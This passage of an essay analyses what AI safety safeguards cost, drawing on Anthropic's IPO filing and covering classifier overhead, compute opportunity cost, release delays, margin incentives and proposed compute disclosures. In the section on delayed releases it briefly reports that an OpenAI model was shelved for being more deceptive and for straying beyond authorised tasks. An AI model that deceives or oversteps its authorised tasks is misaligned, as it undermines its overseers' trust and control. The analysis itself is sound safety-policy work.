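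The cost of running safety classifiers depends more on their overhead than on the exact inference total. Anthropic reported an overhead of 23.7% for its 2025 classifiers and roughly 1% for its newer ones. On $2.7 billion of inference, the older classifiers would cost $640 million and the newer ones $27 million. The $2.7 billion may already include the cost of some classifiers.

### Looking for safety in Anthropic's filings

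Anthropic had to file its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before it could sell shares to the public. An amended version added results for the third quarter of 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. About half, $5.0 billion, went to short-term capacity that Anthropic says costs significantly more than its multi-year contracts.

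Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the filing doesn't report how many tokens the models processed for customers, or the revenue and cost per token. It also doesn't state how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly want American regulators to require these figures, with a common definition of a token. Oil and gas producers already have to report their output, average sale price and average production cost.

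The figures that would help investors judge Anthropic would also help with safety accounting. Researchers usually report a safeguard's overhead in tokens, operations or seconds. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute, but an outsider who doesn't know how many tokens that paid for can't work out what it would cost to have a guard model read them all.

The filing seems to have no separate line for safety. Gan used it to estimate how much compute went to paying customers, but took the safety share from a separate Anthropic publication. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The cost of running a filter would then be part of the compute line, a safety researcher's pay would be part of the $1.7 billion Anthropic spent on staff in the third quarter, and sales lost to a delayed release would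 not appear.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the 6% estimate covers July 13–20. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

If research took 70% of Anthropic's compute, and that week was typical, 6% of research compute would be roughly $400 million for the third quarter. The 70% is an assumption, because the filing gives only a limit for paying customers and doesn't separate research from free users and internal use. The 6% covers only research compute, so it should exclude the classifiers that check customers' requests. It can't show how Anthropic divides its spending between training-time and inference-time methods.

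### The cost of capacity that is already booked

The opportunity cost of a chip is the value of the best other use the laboratory could make of it. Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its near-term costs are largely fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full. Running a filter on booked capacity may therefore leave the quarter's compute bill unchanged, but the filter still has an opportunity cost if it displaces other work.

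These invented prices show how much the cost of an hour on the same chip can vary.

| What the laboratory would do without the safeguard | Cost of using the chip for an hour |
|---|---|
| Leave a booked chip idle | $0.20 for electricity |
| Book one chip fewer in its next long-term contract | $2.50 |
| Avoid renting a chip at short notice | $4 |
| Use the chip to serve paying customers | $10 in lost revenue |

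At $2.50, the company in the earlier examples needed 4.5 billion requests for fine-tuning to recover $500,000 of extra labour costs. With the same methods and traffic, it would need only 1.1 billion at $10 and about 56 billion at $0.20.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that displacing customers could be expensive. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.2 billion and spent about $9 billion on compute. If at most 27% of that compute served paying customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in at least $6.70 on average. The next dollar might bring in less, and some customers would wait instead of leaving. But Gan reports that demand has historically exceeded Anthropic's capacity, so a safeguard that takes chips from customers probably costs more than the rent on those chips.

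The laboratory could take the chips from capability research instead. In Gan's model, this is the cheaper source whenever research uses more than 64% of compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. Research's share might still be below 64%, because the 73% also includes free users and internal use.

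Timing can make either kind of method cheaper. A fine-tuning run can often wait until demand for chips is low, while a filter needs them at peak traffic, when they are also most needed to serve customers. But a laboratory that plans a filter a year ahead can include the chips in its long-term contracts. If it adds the filter in response to an unexpected attack, it may have to pay the short-term price or take chips from other work.

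Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has committed to at least $542 billion of future compute and infrastructure. Contracts of that size risk leaving the laboratory with idle chips if demand disappoints, in which case even best-of-eight could be cheap to run for a while.

### When a release has to wait

Both kinds of safety method can delay a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Filters might catch some of this behaviour, but the problem was in the model itself,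 so the remedy was probably more or different training. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse, which run at inference time, improved. A filter that adds 1% to the compute for each request can therefore be very expensive if the laboratory has to delay releases until it is ready.

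Suppose a new model would have raised Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion by 5%. Each week of delay would cost about $65 million in revenue, and six weeks about $390 million, nearly as much as the rough estimate above for one quarter's safety research compute. The lost profit would be smaller, because the chips reserved for the new model could do other work in the meantime.

The loss from a delay also depends on whether the delay shortens the time the model is on sale. If a rival's model will make it obsolete on a fixed date, the laboratory loses a week of sales for every week of delay. If the model's whole life starts and ends later, the laboratory mostly makes the same sales later.

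A delay should count against a safeguard only if the safeguard caused it. If other release tests need four more weeks, a filter that needs three more weeks causes no delay, while one that needs six delays the release by two weeks.

Delaying capability research can also make people safer. In Gan's model, taking compute from capability research reduces risk 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower progress leaves more time for safety research before dangerous capabilities arrive. A laboratory that counts only lost sales would record the delay only as a cost.

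### Could profit margins bias the choice?

Accounting categories could influence which method a laboratory prefers. In Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, a filter that cost $270 million would lower the gross margin from 40% to 34%, because it adds to the cost of serving customers. Spending the same amount on safety training would leave the margin at 40%, because training counts as research. The company's overall loss would be the same either way. Managers who want to show investors a high gross margin therefore have a reason to prefer training.

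Other managers may have the opposite incentive. A research director with too few chips might prefer a filter that another department pays for. Both arguments are inferences from incentives, and confirming either would require records of how laboratories made these decisions, which they don't normally publish.

One detail of Anthropic's filing weakens the argument about margins. Forlini reports that the company is trying to improve its ratio of revenue to compute, which counts training and inference together. Moving a dollar from safety training to filters doesn't change this ratio unless it also affects sales. But trying to improve the ratio discourages spending on both kinds of method if they bring in no revenue. The ratio fell from just over 2 to 1.72 in the third quarter, so the pressure to limit such spending may have grown.

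There is better evidence that laboratories have reasons to spend too little on safety overall. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, notes that the filing describes harms as possible costs to Anthropic, not to the people who suffer them. A company that counted only its own losses would stop adding safeguards too early. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company does its safety research in-house because the work has both "for-profit value" and public benefit. Safety work without commercial value may be harder to fund, although that is also an inference.

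Anthropic has some legal room to resist this pressure because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But this duty doesn't specify how much profit the company should give up for a given reduction in risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down the company's "willingness to pay real costs for safety". If so, Anthropic may spend more on safety than it wants investors to notice.

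One could also argue that all these costs are too small to matter compared with the possible harms. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, a $270 million safeguard is worth buying as long as it lowers the probability by at least 0.0027 percentage points, or about one in 37,000.

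This is a strong argument for buying cheap safeguards without waiting for precise accounts, but a much weaker guide to choosing between expensive methods. A probe that adds almost no compute and blocks few harmless requests hardly needs a cost analysis. For expensive methods, the difficulty is that nobody can measure a change of one in 37,000, so almost any safeguard could pass the test, even one that has no effect.

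Compute is also limited in the short run, whatever the laboratory is willing to pay. OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning in some launches, and it could have used those chips for other safety work. Wasting compute on a weak safeguard is more serious when the possible harm is enormous. Costs affect how much protection a laboratory can get, even though they may not decide whether it should protect against catastrophe.

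### What a safety comparison should disclose

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that laboratories publish regular reports on how they use their compute, which independent auditors would check. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see matches the report and that the laboratory has no hidden compute. The proposal's main purpose is to help slow AI development, but the reports would also fill some of the gaps in safety accounts.

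*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of such a report. In it, safeguard classifiers use 4% of compute, serving customers uses 19%, and research that doesn't advance capabilities uses another 4%. In a second example, with much less capability research, serving customers uses 51% and the classifiers use 11%. In both examples, the classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does, as one would expect of compute used on every request. The figures are illustrative, but separating classifiers from research would correct the main omission in Anthropic's 6%.

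Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because the same work can serve both. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work, so that companies can't evade a limit on capability work by relabelling it as safety. That makes sense for enforcing a limit, but it would understate a laboratory's safety spending. A report meant both to enforce a limit and to measure safety spending should show the doubtful cases separately.

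Totals for a whole laboratory still wouldn't show whether fine-tuning or a filter was the better choice for a particular model. For that, a comparison needs to disclose:

- the attack success rate, false refusals and general ability of the whole system with each method, using the same judge and giving attackers equal effort;
- the safeguards that were already in place, and how many attacks get past both old and new;
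- every fixed cost, including data, staff time, failed runs, the search for settings, and the training of any verifier;
- the compute added to each request, including the verifier's, with the length of the requests and answers;
- the delay before the first word and before the complete answer, with the batch size;
- the expected number of requests, and how long the method will last before it needs replacing;
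- the price of a chip-hour, and what the chips would otherwise have done;
- any delay to the release that the method caused.
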